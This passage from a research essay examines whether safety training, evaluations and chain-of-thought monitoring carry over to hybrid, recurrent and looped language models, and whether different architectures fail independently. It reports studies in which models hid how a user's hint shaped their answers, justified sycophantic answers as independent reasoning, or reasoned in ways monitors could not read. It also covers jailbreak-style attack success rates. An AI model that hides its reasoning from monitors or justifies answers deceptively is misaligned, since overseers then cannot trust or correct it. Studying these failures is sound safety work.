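Wang, Paliotta and colleagues trained the new models to imitate the original transformer's answers and token probabilities, then applied supervised fine-tuning and finally DPO, with the original transformer as the reference model. The DPO loss can compare a hybrid with a transformer because it uses only their probabilities.

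The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Mamba-2 layers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, with a correction for length.

| Attention layers kept | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 8.00 | 22.9% |
| 50% | 7.32 | 26.8% |
| 25% | 6.74 | 22.8% |
| 12.5% | 6.48 | 20.3% |
| None | 5.64 | 14.5% |

With half its attention layers replaced by Mamba layers, the model scored somewhat lower on one test and somewhat higher on the other. The higher score probably comes from the extra training rather than the Mamba layers. When the team converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same proportion without DPO, the resulting models won about 19% of comparisons, against 20.9% for the original. Replacing all the attention layers clearly hurt performance, and DPO did not restore it.

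In a half-converted Zephyr-7B, DPO also helped only after fine-tuning. Imitation alone gave an MT-Bench score of 5.55. Adding only fine-tuning gave 5.61, adding only DPO gave 5.42, and adding both gave 6.69. A plausible reason is that DPO shifts probability between answers, so the model must first be able to write decent ones. The team didn't put a transformer through the same steps, so this could be true of any architecture.

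Chat scores are a loose proxy for alignment. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is a bit closer to what safety researchers care about. DPO raised TruthfulQA scores by 6 to 15.5 points on four half-converted Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models.

Two years later, preference training is routine on much larger hybrids. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, and then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and on software engineering, followed by RLHF to improve instruction following and robustness.

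The October report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), adds another step for its 120-billion-parameter model. Nvidia trains several specialised teachers, one of them for alignment, and then trains a single student to match them on text that the student itself writes. For safety, the developers mostly reused the fine-tuning data from Nemotron 3 Ultra and added examples about dangerous weapons-related knowledge and demographic bias. Data of this kind is just text, so nobody has to port it. (The smaller Lightning model skips RLHF altogether.)

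This shows that RLHF is practical on a hybrid model at scale, but not whether the resulting refusals are as robust as a transformer's. Testing that would require training a matched hybrid and transformer on the same preferences.

### Errors that build up in the recurrent state

The mathematics of preference training carries over more easily than the engineering. Han and colleagues, whose Ring-linear models needed closely matched software before long reinforcement learning runs were stable, traced the collapses to a disagreement between two programs. One program generates answers quickly, and another computes the training updates. The update weights each token by the ratio

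ρ = π_training(token) / π_generation(token)

Before the model has changed, ρ should be exactly 1, but in extreme cases the team found tokens with a probability of 1 in the generation program and 0 in the training program.

Most of the causes they list would affect a transformer too, such as small differences in how the programs normalise vectors or choose between experts (alternative feed-forward networks within a layer). Recurrence adds another cause, because a recurrent layer rewrites its state at every token and carries each rounding error into the next update. A transformer writes each cache entry once, so a rounding error in one entry doesn't spread to the others. A small update to a large recurrent state can also be lost entirely in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 comes out as 256.

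The remedy is to store the state in 32-bit numbers. After that and the other corrections, Han and colleagues did not have to change the reinforcement learning algorithm. They could also use the generation program's probabilities directly in the ratio, which gave higher rewards late in training than the common practice of recomputing them.

DPO mostly avoids this problem, because it trains on stored answers and one program computes all the probabilities. But users' answers still come from the generation program. If a developer tests a hybrid with a 32-bit state and serves it with a 16-bit one, its behaviour could drift from what the testers saw, especially in long conversations. Lower precision isn't always harmful. Nvidia reports that a mostly 4-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Super, with different precisions for different parts of the model, kept a median of 99.62% of the original's accuracy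 across 36 benchmarks. The risk is greater when a developer reuses a setting from a transformer without checking it.

Some recurrent designs can fail even with perfect arithmetic. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies Gated DeltaNet-2, a successor to the Gated DeltaNet mechanism in Qwen3.5. In the original mechanism, a layer reads and subtracts old content along the same direction, the key k. Gated DeltaNet-2 gives each coordinate of the key its own erasing strength, in a vector b, so the layer reads along b ⊙ k (each coordinate of k multiplied by its strength) but still subtracts along k.

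Erasing k should leave a stored item at right angles to k unchanged, and in the original design it does. In the new design, the item is generally not at right angles to b ⊙ k, so the read returns some amount γ and the layer subtracts γk. If the item had length 1, its length grows to √(1 + γ²), so the attempt to erase makes the memory larger.

One such step does little harm, but the growth can compound. In an example from the paper, two alternating keys enlarge the memory by 7.75% every two tokens, even though the memory fades by 1% per token and the layer writes nothing new. At that rate, the memory doubles about every 19 tokens and exceeds the largest 32-bit number after roughly 2,400 tokens.

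That sequence is artificial, so the team also trained models of about 1.6 billion parameters on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. They counted a run as failed when its loss became NaN (not a number).

| Type of run | Pure linear model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 of 4 failed | 2 of 4 failed |
| Post-training from random weights | 1 of 4 failed | 3 of 4 failed |
| Post-training after successful pretraining | 0 of 3 failed | 0 of 2 failed |

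Attention layers evidently gave no protection, since the hybrids failed at least as often. The post-training figures are less alarming for alignment than they look, because "post-training" here means supervised training on questions about long documents, without any preference data. All four failures also started from random weights, which isn't how anyone builds a chat model, and one of them repeated a run that had finished with the same seeds. When pretraining came first, as it normally does, all five runs finished, although a true failure rate of 45% would still produce five runs without a failure about 5% of the time.

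The runs that finished are in some ways more troubling than the ones that failed. In one, a number in the recurrent state reached 3 × 10³⁶, about 1% of the 32-bit limit, and training still completed with a finite loss. When the team replayed a failed run, they found that the memory had collapsed towards a single dominant direction before it overflowed, which leaves very little room for separate items. People who train transformers learn to watch the loss curve, but here there was little sign of trouble in it, so the size of the recurrent state needs to be monitored separately.

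To fix the design, Zhang, Hao and colleagues split the erasing strength evenly between the two steps, so that the layer both reads and subtracts along √b ⊙ k. Erasing can then never enlarge the memory. The split also weakens some writes, so they added a second write path and limited it according to how fast the old memory fades. They prove that the memory then grows no faster than the square root of the text's length, as long as the incoming values stay bounded.

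The fix didn't reduce overall performance. On the long-context test RULER at 128,000 tokens, the average score rose from 4.8 to 11.6 in the pure linear model and from 8.6 to 8.8 in the hybrid. The original Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention already erase symmetrically, so the widely used hybrids built on them don't have this flaw.

### Does alignment survive conversion?

A developer can convert a transformer into a hybrid before or after aligning it. Han and colleagues converted first when they built the Ring-linear models. They started with base transformers pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, replaced most of the attention with linear attention, and continued pretraining for another 600 billion tokens on the smaller model and a trillion on the larger one. This restored more than 98% of the original performance in most categories, with small deficits in reasoning and professional knowledge.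 They did the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only afterwards, so the conversion could not damage the models' alignment.

Converting an aligned model to a new architecture would avoid the need to align it again, if the alignment survived. The usual measure of a good conversion is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted the transformer Pythia-1B into a model with no attention. They first trained a linear approximation of attention, then used it as the starting point for Mamba layers. The converted model reached a perplexity of 14.01, close to the original's 13.86, although some gaps remained on tasks that require recall from the prompt.

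A model can predict text well and still lose an important behaviour. In *Stuck on "A"*, Bao (2026) replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Kimi Delta Attention and trained the new model to match the original's predictions. Its perplexity was about 14% higher than the original's, but its accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 50.6% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

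Bao tested whether the converted model had lost the material by writing 161 new questions and asking each one four times, rotating the options so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter. If a model can identify the correct answer, the letter it chooses should change with that answer's position. The converted model chose "A" 81% of the time and gave the same letter in all four versions of 106 questions, so much of the damage was in the link between an answer and its label.

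A further 1,000 training steps, mostly on multiple-choice questions, raised C-Eval accuracy to 41.3%. The number of questions on which the model stuck to one letter fell from 106 to 47. Perplexity got slightly worse even as the behaviour improved. Bao adds that some knowledge may also have been lost.

This result comes from one tiny model, and the main matching stage used only 57 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what the smaller Ring model received. Training on more tokens might well have prevented the damage. Still, many alignment tests are multiple-choice, including the two-choice questions that Paulo and colleagues used to compute steering vectors. If a freshly converted model scores badly on such a test, its values could have changed, or it could just be biased toward answering "A".

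After the repair, Bao trained the model to adopt a persona, using supervised fine-tuning and one round of DPO on 545 pairs. The model then ranked the preferred answer first on 79.2% of held-out pairs, up from 62.5%, and its C-Eval score stayed level. A second round of DPO only made the model repeat itself. The experiment shows that a converted model can learn a persona. The paper describes this as persona alignment surviving conversion, but the original was a base model without the persona, so the result isn't evidence of that. Bao also lists unstable refusals among the model's limitations.

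Software errors make such experiments harder to interpret because their effects can be mistaken for properties of the architecture. At one point Bao's new layers received the stored memory but did not use it, so the text turned to garbage from the second token, and several tests wrongly suggested that the model had not adopted the persona. Moudgil and colleagues had to replace the first version of their paper because a bug had prevented the gates that control forgetting from training properly.

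Wang, Paliotta and colleagues converted models that were already aligned, but they trained their main chat models with DPO again afterwards, and the chat scores are weak evidence about refusals. A more direct test would be to convert an aligned transformer without further preference training and run the same refusal tests before and after. Since refusal seems to follow a direction that researchers can map between architectures, they could also check whether that direction still controls refusals in the converted model.

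There is some reason to expect losses. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families against a wide range of attacks. Some were existing models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model, a form of distillation. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct this way raised the success rate of one type of attack, which adds misleading text to the prompt, from 7.9% to 58.6% on one dataset. The architecture didn't change, so the harm must have come from the extra training.

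Conversion involves similar training on another model's output. One advantage is that the teacher can be the aligned model itself, with its refusals intact. But the student can only imitate refusals that appear in the training data. If the prompts include few harmful requests, the student's tendency to refuse them is presumably among the first things to fade. A cautious developer would include such requests in the conversion data and repeat the preference training at the end.

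A hybrid that gets its own full safety training can do very well. The three safest of the 32 models ranked by Li and colleagues were two transformers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and one hybrid, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The ranking uses each model's worst result across several attack settings, averaged over five datasets, so a model can't rank high just by resisting the easy attacks.

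This result should not be credited to the recurrent layers. Alibaba built a second model, Qwen3-Next Instruct, with the same base and architecture, and it was less safe than several ordinary transformers, including two Gemma 3 models and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral. The two Alibaba models differ mainly in their post-training. Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about architecture because developers' safety data and methods differ too much.

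The closest thing to a fair comparison in their data is between Qwen3-Next Thinking and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a transformer Alibaba released two months earlier. The figures are attack success rates on SorryBench, one of the five datasets.

| Type of attack | Qwen3-30B Thinking (transformer) | Qwen3-Next Thinking (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading text added to the prompt | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Tampering with the start of the model's response | 15.2% | 10.5% |

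The hybrid is weaker against one attack and stronger against the other. The two models also differ in size and probably in training data, so these modest gaps may be unrelated to attention.

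## Which safety evaluations survive a change of architecture?

Attack success rates of 5.8% for a hybrid and 2.0% for a transformer are a fair comparison of how the two models responded to the same prompts. But developers mostly use behavioural test scores to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and their grounds for doing so come from experience with transformers. Only further experiments can show whether a test is valid for a new architecture, that is, whether a given score predicts the same behaviour there as it does in a transformer.

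### A sycophancy test on a new architecture

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A simple test asks each question twice, once plainly and once with the user's own guess added. The total effect of the guess is

TE = P(answer matches guess | guess shown) − P(answer matches guess | guess not shown)

Suppose a lab runs this test on twenty transformers and also measures how often each one gives in to a mistaken user during a 30,000-token conversation. If models with a TE of 10 points reliably give in about 15% of the time, the lab can use this test instead of running the long conversations. The lab then tests a recurrent model and gets 10 points again.

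The 10 points are as solid as before, but the 15% is now a guess, because behaviour in a long conversation also depends on what the model retains. A recurrent model might lose the evidence from the start of the conversation but retain roughly what the user believes, and so give in far more often. It might instead lose the user's opinion and give in less. To find out, the lab would have to run the long test on recurrent models too, preferably several, since an unusual result from one model could be due to its training.

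Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for sycophancy or any other safety evaluation. The closest available evidence concerns models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested several versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer, for sycophancy. The user's guess at the answer was always correct, so a model that relied on it should have become more accurate. These are the results on school math problems.

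| Version of the model | Accuracy without the guess | Accuracy with the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.2% | 45.9% |
| Trained to write out its reasoning | 61.9% | 58.7% |
| CODI (hidden reasoning) | 55.5% | 30.7% |
| SIM-CoT (hidden reasoning) | 56.1% | 29.5% |

CODI has a TE of about −25 points, meaning it gets much worse when someone gives it the right answer. The model is more likely confused than strongly independent of the user, perhaps because its training problems never included a remark of this kind. Although the test ran without trouble, its result probably has little to do with sycophancy.

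A converted model can also get a misleading score because it favors one answer letter. Bao's converted hybrid, which chose "A" 81% of the time, would often give the same letter with or without the user's guess, so its TE would be close to zero and it would appear not to be sycophantic.

A positive control would catch both problems. Before trusting a low score, testers can tell the model to agree with the user and check that the score rises. If it doesn't, they can't interpret the low score as resistance.

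### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Some evaluations also depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works on transformers.

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written token, which the model produces at the last layer and then takes as input at the first. If each layer counts as one step, a 60-layer model can take at most 60 steps in a row before it has to write a token. A calculation with 1,000 dependent steps therefore has to pass through text at least 16 times.

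For hard enough tasks, a transformer needs to write out some of its reasoning. On easier tasks it may do so only because it tends to, which is a weaker basis for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues note that even when some of the reasoning must appear in the text, the incriminating part could be missing, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also warn that new architectures could remove the need for written reasoning, and suggest that developers consider this before adopting one.

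A recurrent or hybrid model still has to write out intermediate results when it works through a long problem. Mamba's state, for example, passes from one token to the next within the same layer, so it never carries information back to an earlier layer.

However, recurrent layers may allow somewhat more reasoning between written tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures this as the longest chain of basic operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

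layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where width is the length of each token's vector and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of about a million tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Redwood Research finds that Kimi K3's linear attention gives it significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers have, and considers this somewhat concerning.

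The increase is probably limited because the recurrent update is linear. Linear updates can be combined in neighbouring pairs, then the pairs combined, and so on, so a million updates take about 20 rounds. Each round involves multiplying matrices, which takes several operations where a plain sum takes one, so the depth per layer rises by some modest factor. An older kind of recurrent network with a nonlinear update generally couldn't be regrouped this way, and its depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

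### Lower monitorability in the newest models

The most recent measurements of frontier models are discouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. The score reflects both how often this monitor detects the behavior when it occurred and how often it correctly reports its absence. Astra scores lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning.

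Much of the gap arises because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests the gap largely disappears when both models write longer chains of equal length. But it persists in one set of health questions, where a patient's stated opinion shifts Astra's answers and Astra justifies them in writing as if it had reached them independently. Astra can also do far more without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

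Monitors given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This is only somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring actions and outputs alone works far less well than reading the reasoning.

It is unclear how much of the decline comes from architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a report in The Information that Astra uses "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times on each token before it writes the next one, so it can take more steps without writing anything down. Despite the similar name, recurrent depth is different from the recurrent memory in Mamba.

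Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, attributes the drop to greater intelligence rather than architecture. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Outsiders can't determine the cause without knowing the design.

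In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI is less able to rely on reading chains of thought. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything. None of these changes requires a new architecture. If he is right, a developer who keeps the transformer to protect this form of monitoring could lose much of it anyway.

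### What happens when a model loops more

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of loops more directly in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used Ouro, a family of small looped transformers from ByteDance whose number of loops can be changed after training. The user's guess was again the correct answer, and in the stress tests the prompt told the model to hide the guess's influence.

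The score adjusts for answers the model would have got right without the guess. Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time without the guess and 80% with it. Then at least 30 of every 80 correct answers, or 37.5%, depend on the guess. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.30/0.375, or 80%. Scores above 100% count as 100%.

The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro became harder to monitor on three of eight tasks when the team raised its number of loops from the default four to eight. Under one of the stress tests, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither shorter reasoning nor changes in accuracy explained the pattern. In the examples the team examined, the eight-loop model tended to leave out the guess or present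 it as a check on its own work.

This comparison changes only the number of loops, so it is the best evidence that extra hidden computation can reduce monitorability. However, eight loops is twice Ouro's default, and a model designed to run at that depth might behave differently.

The team also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, another looped model, with six models that don't loop. Three of the six are Qwen3.5 hybrids, so the results offer a rough check on whether recurrent layers hide reasoning, though the paper doesn't discuss them that way. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks under the same stress test.

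| Model | Architecture | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Hybrid | 79.3% |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | Looped transformer | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 76.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Transformer | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Transformer | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Hybrid | 69.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Transformer | 66.2% |

The hybrids average 75% and the ordinary transformers 70%, so there is no sign that recurrent layers make written reasoning less informative. The models also differ in size and training, and either difference could easily explain a five-point gap.

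The scores are also noisy. The study made four attempts per question and counted only questions on which the guess seemed to help. If a model has an even chance of being right and ignores the guess completely, luck will make the guess appear to help on about 36% of questions. A monitor that correctly flags nothing would then lower the model's score. (The comparison between loop depths is less exposed to this, because a question had to show an effect at all three depths tested.)

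Some looped designs could undermine safety evaluations more than extra depth alone would. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only its own cache entries. If the loops share a cache, an early loop at one token can read what a late loop stored at the previous token, so information can return to an earlier stage of computation without passing through text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that the written tokens could then be arbitrary filler while the real reasoning happens in the cache. An evaluator would need to know how the cache works as well as how many loops the model runs.

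### Monitoring a model that doesn't write its reasoning

CODI removes the written reasoning entirely, leaving no chain of thought to read. After processing a question, the model takes the final-layer vector that would normally produce a word and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this several times and then answers in ordinary text. On the math problems, the same base model scored 25.5% when trained to answer directly, 55.5% when trained with CODI and 61.9% when trained to write out its steps. Hidden reasoning therefore improved accuracy by about four fifths as much as written reasoning did.

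Companies have commercial reasons to build such models. Zuzanna Stamirowska of Pathway told Lorica that putting reasoning into words is not the best way to reason. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Pathway's researchers say their BDH-CQ model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model.

Ferreira and colleagues tested what could replace the missing text. They fine-tuned all the versions to use the guess, so that there was something to detect, then trained several monitors to recognise when the guess had changed an answer. With or without written reasoning, the best monitor in most cases was a probe on the activations at the answer.

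Reading the written reasoning helped on math, where the guess often left a visible contradiction. When the guess had changed the answer, the final answer conflicted with the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, the models could usually write something plausible in support of the guess, and reading the reasoning did not help.

The monitors for hidden reasoning were less dependable on new questions. When the probe moved from one set of commonsense questions to another, its AUROC fell by 0.05 on the model that writes its reasoning, 0.17 on CODI and 0.25 on SIM-CoT, where it ended at 0.53, barely better than guessing. SIM-CoT's decoder is meant to translate the model's hidden steps into text, but on these questions it produced the same uninformative pattern every time.

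So monitoring a model may still be possible without the text, but the monitor is harder to trust. These probes also needed labelled examples of the behaviour, which the researchers could get by rerunning each question without the guess. A developer may have no such examples for a behaviour like covert sabotage. The study also used only one model, a transformer with a billion parameters.

A probe can also score well without detecting any reasoning. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model on a task in which the input sometimes leaked the reward, then fitted probes at every loop. All of them reached an AUROC of 1.0, but so did probes on the same model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input alone. The probes could have been detecting the leak in the prompt, which would not show how the model used it. Anyone replacing chain-of-thought monitoring with probes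 should run both controls.

The decoding method also affects what an evaluation finds in a model's hidden states, so one decoder might find something suspicious where another finds nothing. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes earlier work by Lu and colleagues on a looped transformer doing arithmetic, in which the readability of hidden states depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

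### Testing what a fixed-size memory loses

Recurrent models need an additional kind of test even when they write out all their reasoning, because they can lose an instruction before they have to act on it.

If a recurrent head's forget gate averages 0.999, an instruction stored there and never refreshed keeps 90% of its strength after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. Other heads may keep it for longer, but later text can also interfere with what they hold. If a model passes 1,000 safety prompts of about 100 tokens each, testers can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of prompts like those, but they have learned almost nothing about how it behaves when a 10,000-token document follows the system prompt.

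Transformers can also neglect old instructions, but a purely recurrent model may no longer have them at all.

The RULER scores given earlier don't show how quickly this happens. Sunku Mohan and colleagues tested Mamba at only 1,000 tokens. Zhang, Hao and colleagues tested larger models at 128,000 tokens, but that is twice the length of the longest text the models were trained on, so the low scores may reflect training more than memory. RULER also tests recall rather than obedience.

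A hybrid model can repeat its safety rule without following it, as Afendulev and colleagues found when they erased the recurrent state. Asking a model to repeat the rule is therefore no substitute for testing whether the model follows it.

No published study appears to measure how long a safety instruction keeps working in a recurrent or hybrid model compared with a matched transformer. In a fairly simple experiment, testers would place a rule at the start, follow it with 100 to 100,000 tokens of text, and then ask the model both to state the rule and to do something that violates it. The text in between should include both neutral passages and competing instructions, since the model may retain the rule through one but not the other.

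Evaluators would also need to rerun each failed test with the rule repeated just before the request. If the model then refuses, it had probably lost track of the rule, and a developer could fix that by restating the rule at intervals. If it still complies with the request, the problem is more likely in its safety training.

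## Do different architectures fail independently?

If a recurrent model loses a safety rule halfway through a long document, a transformer may not make the same mistake. A developer who runs both and compares their answers could then catch the error. A second architecture is useful as a backup only to the extent that the two fail on different inputs.

Suppose each of two models fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 0.01% of inputs. If the models always fail on the same inputs, the figure stays at 1% and the second model adds nothing. Engineers were already asking in the 1980s where ordinary programs fall between these two figures.

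### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists train control, reactor protection and Airbus flight controls among its uses.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the best-known test of that assumption, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million inputs that resembled real use. The versions were reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%.

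If the versions failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail on at most about 170 of the million inputs. In the experiment, exactly two versions failed on 551 inputs, and larger groups failed on others, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. A group of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, a rate 18 times lower than that of a single version. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been more than 450 times lower.

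Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programmers were students working without a proper development process, that the testing was too light, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed far less often than those in the critics' own experiments. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson concede that the inputs may have been unusually hard. They also objected that the critics had counted only identical faults, whereas a vote fails when versions go wrong at the same time, whatever the cause. Their best evidence is a NASA project that produced 20 versions using a process close to the one the critics favoured. A team that included one of the critics analysed those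 versions and again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

The critics were partly right about the development process, though. According to Bishop, voting among three of the NASA versions cut the failure rate only fourfold, while a later flight-control project with stricter rules and more testing cut it 13-fold. He also suggests that the missile program was close to a worst case. It combined many conditions with OR, so an error in one condition stayed hidden unless all the others were false. Errors in different versions therefore tended to surface on the same inputs.

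Many of the shared faults in these experiments came from the specification, which every team used. In one reactor-protection project, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The choice of programming language had little effect on how many faults the versions shared.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found a modest benefit from using two formal languages instead of one. In the experiment, language models translated programming tasks into formal logic. When two translations in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. With translations in two different languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%.

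For language models, the training data is perhaps the closest thing to a shared specification, and the architecture is more like the programming language. The analogy is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that a new architecture trained on the same text would fail independently.

### Why separate versions fail together

Many of the joint failures in the missile experiment came from faults with no obvious connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the program. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that we should expect such failures if some inputs are harder than others.

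Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate, p. On any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging that over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value predicted under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs.

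For example, suppose each version has a 50% chance of failing on any input in a hard 1% and never fails on the rest. The failure rate p is 0.5%, so if failures were independent, we would expect two versions to fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. The actual rate is 1% × 50% × 50%, or 0.25%, which is 100 times higher. This happens even though the teams never communicated, because they all faced the same hard inputs. Since a variance can't be negative, versions written by one method can never do better than independence on average.

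Littlewood and Miller extended the result in 1989 to versions written by two different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. It can also be negative, for example when A's hard 1% of inputs doesn't overlap with B's. A and B then never fail together, which is better than independence. Bishop describes a real case in which two reactor-protection programs had faults in similar functions. One fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so at least one program was always right.

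The formulas also imply that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because 2θ_Aθ_B is never larger than θ_A² + θ_B². A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two versions from the better method. If, on every input, A fails 10% of the time and B fails 30% of the time, an A–A pair fails together on 1% of inputs and an A–B pair on 3%.

For neural networks, we can treat each training run with a new random seed as a version, and everything else (architecture, data and later training) as the method. The test of architectural diversity is whether changing only the architecture makes the covariance smaller than the variance within one architecture.

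### Error correlations between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choices would have matched 13% of the time. Agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same company.

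More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after adjusting for architecture and company. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 5 points more often than two average models. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the increase was nearly 14 points, while sharing a company added only 2 points. If this trend continues, buying from a second supplier will give less protection as models improve.

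The 7.6 points are weak evidence about architecture in the sense used here. The label names the software class that runs the model, such as Llama, Qwen2 or Gemma2, and nearly all of these are transformers with small differences. Only one of the 349 models, Falcon3-Mamba-7B, is listed as a state-space model. Yi-1.5-34B and Falcon3-10B both carry the Llama label even though they come from different companies. But many models with the same label are fine-tuned or merged versions of one company's base model, so they also share pretraining data and much of their weights. The 7.6 points probably reflect common ancestry more than common design.

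Random choice is also a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracts particular wrong answers. They then computed

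κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means giving the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one model is wrong. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

The study also measured how differently the models write by compressing two models' answers together, since texts with common patterns compress better as a pair. The average κ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect on κ. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve their shared errors, but the study doesn't show what makes models write differently. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance predicts.

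Correlated errors quickly limit the value of adding more models. If N models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of r, averaging their answers is worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unknown quantities, and found a correlation of 0.59 between single estimates from different models. At that correlation, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.7. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

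Correlation between models' forecasting errors is a much-cited kind of evidence that they fail together, and it is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper concludes that they act as a single oracle with noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions resolve to yes, the errors of two programs that output unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would correlate at 0.75.

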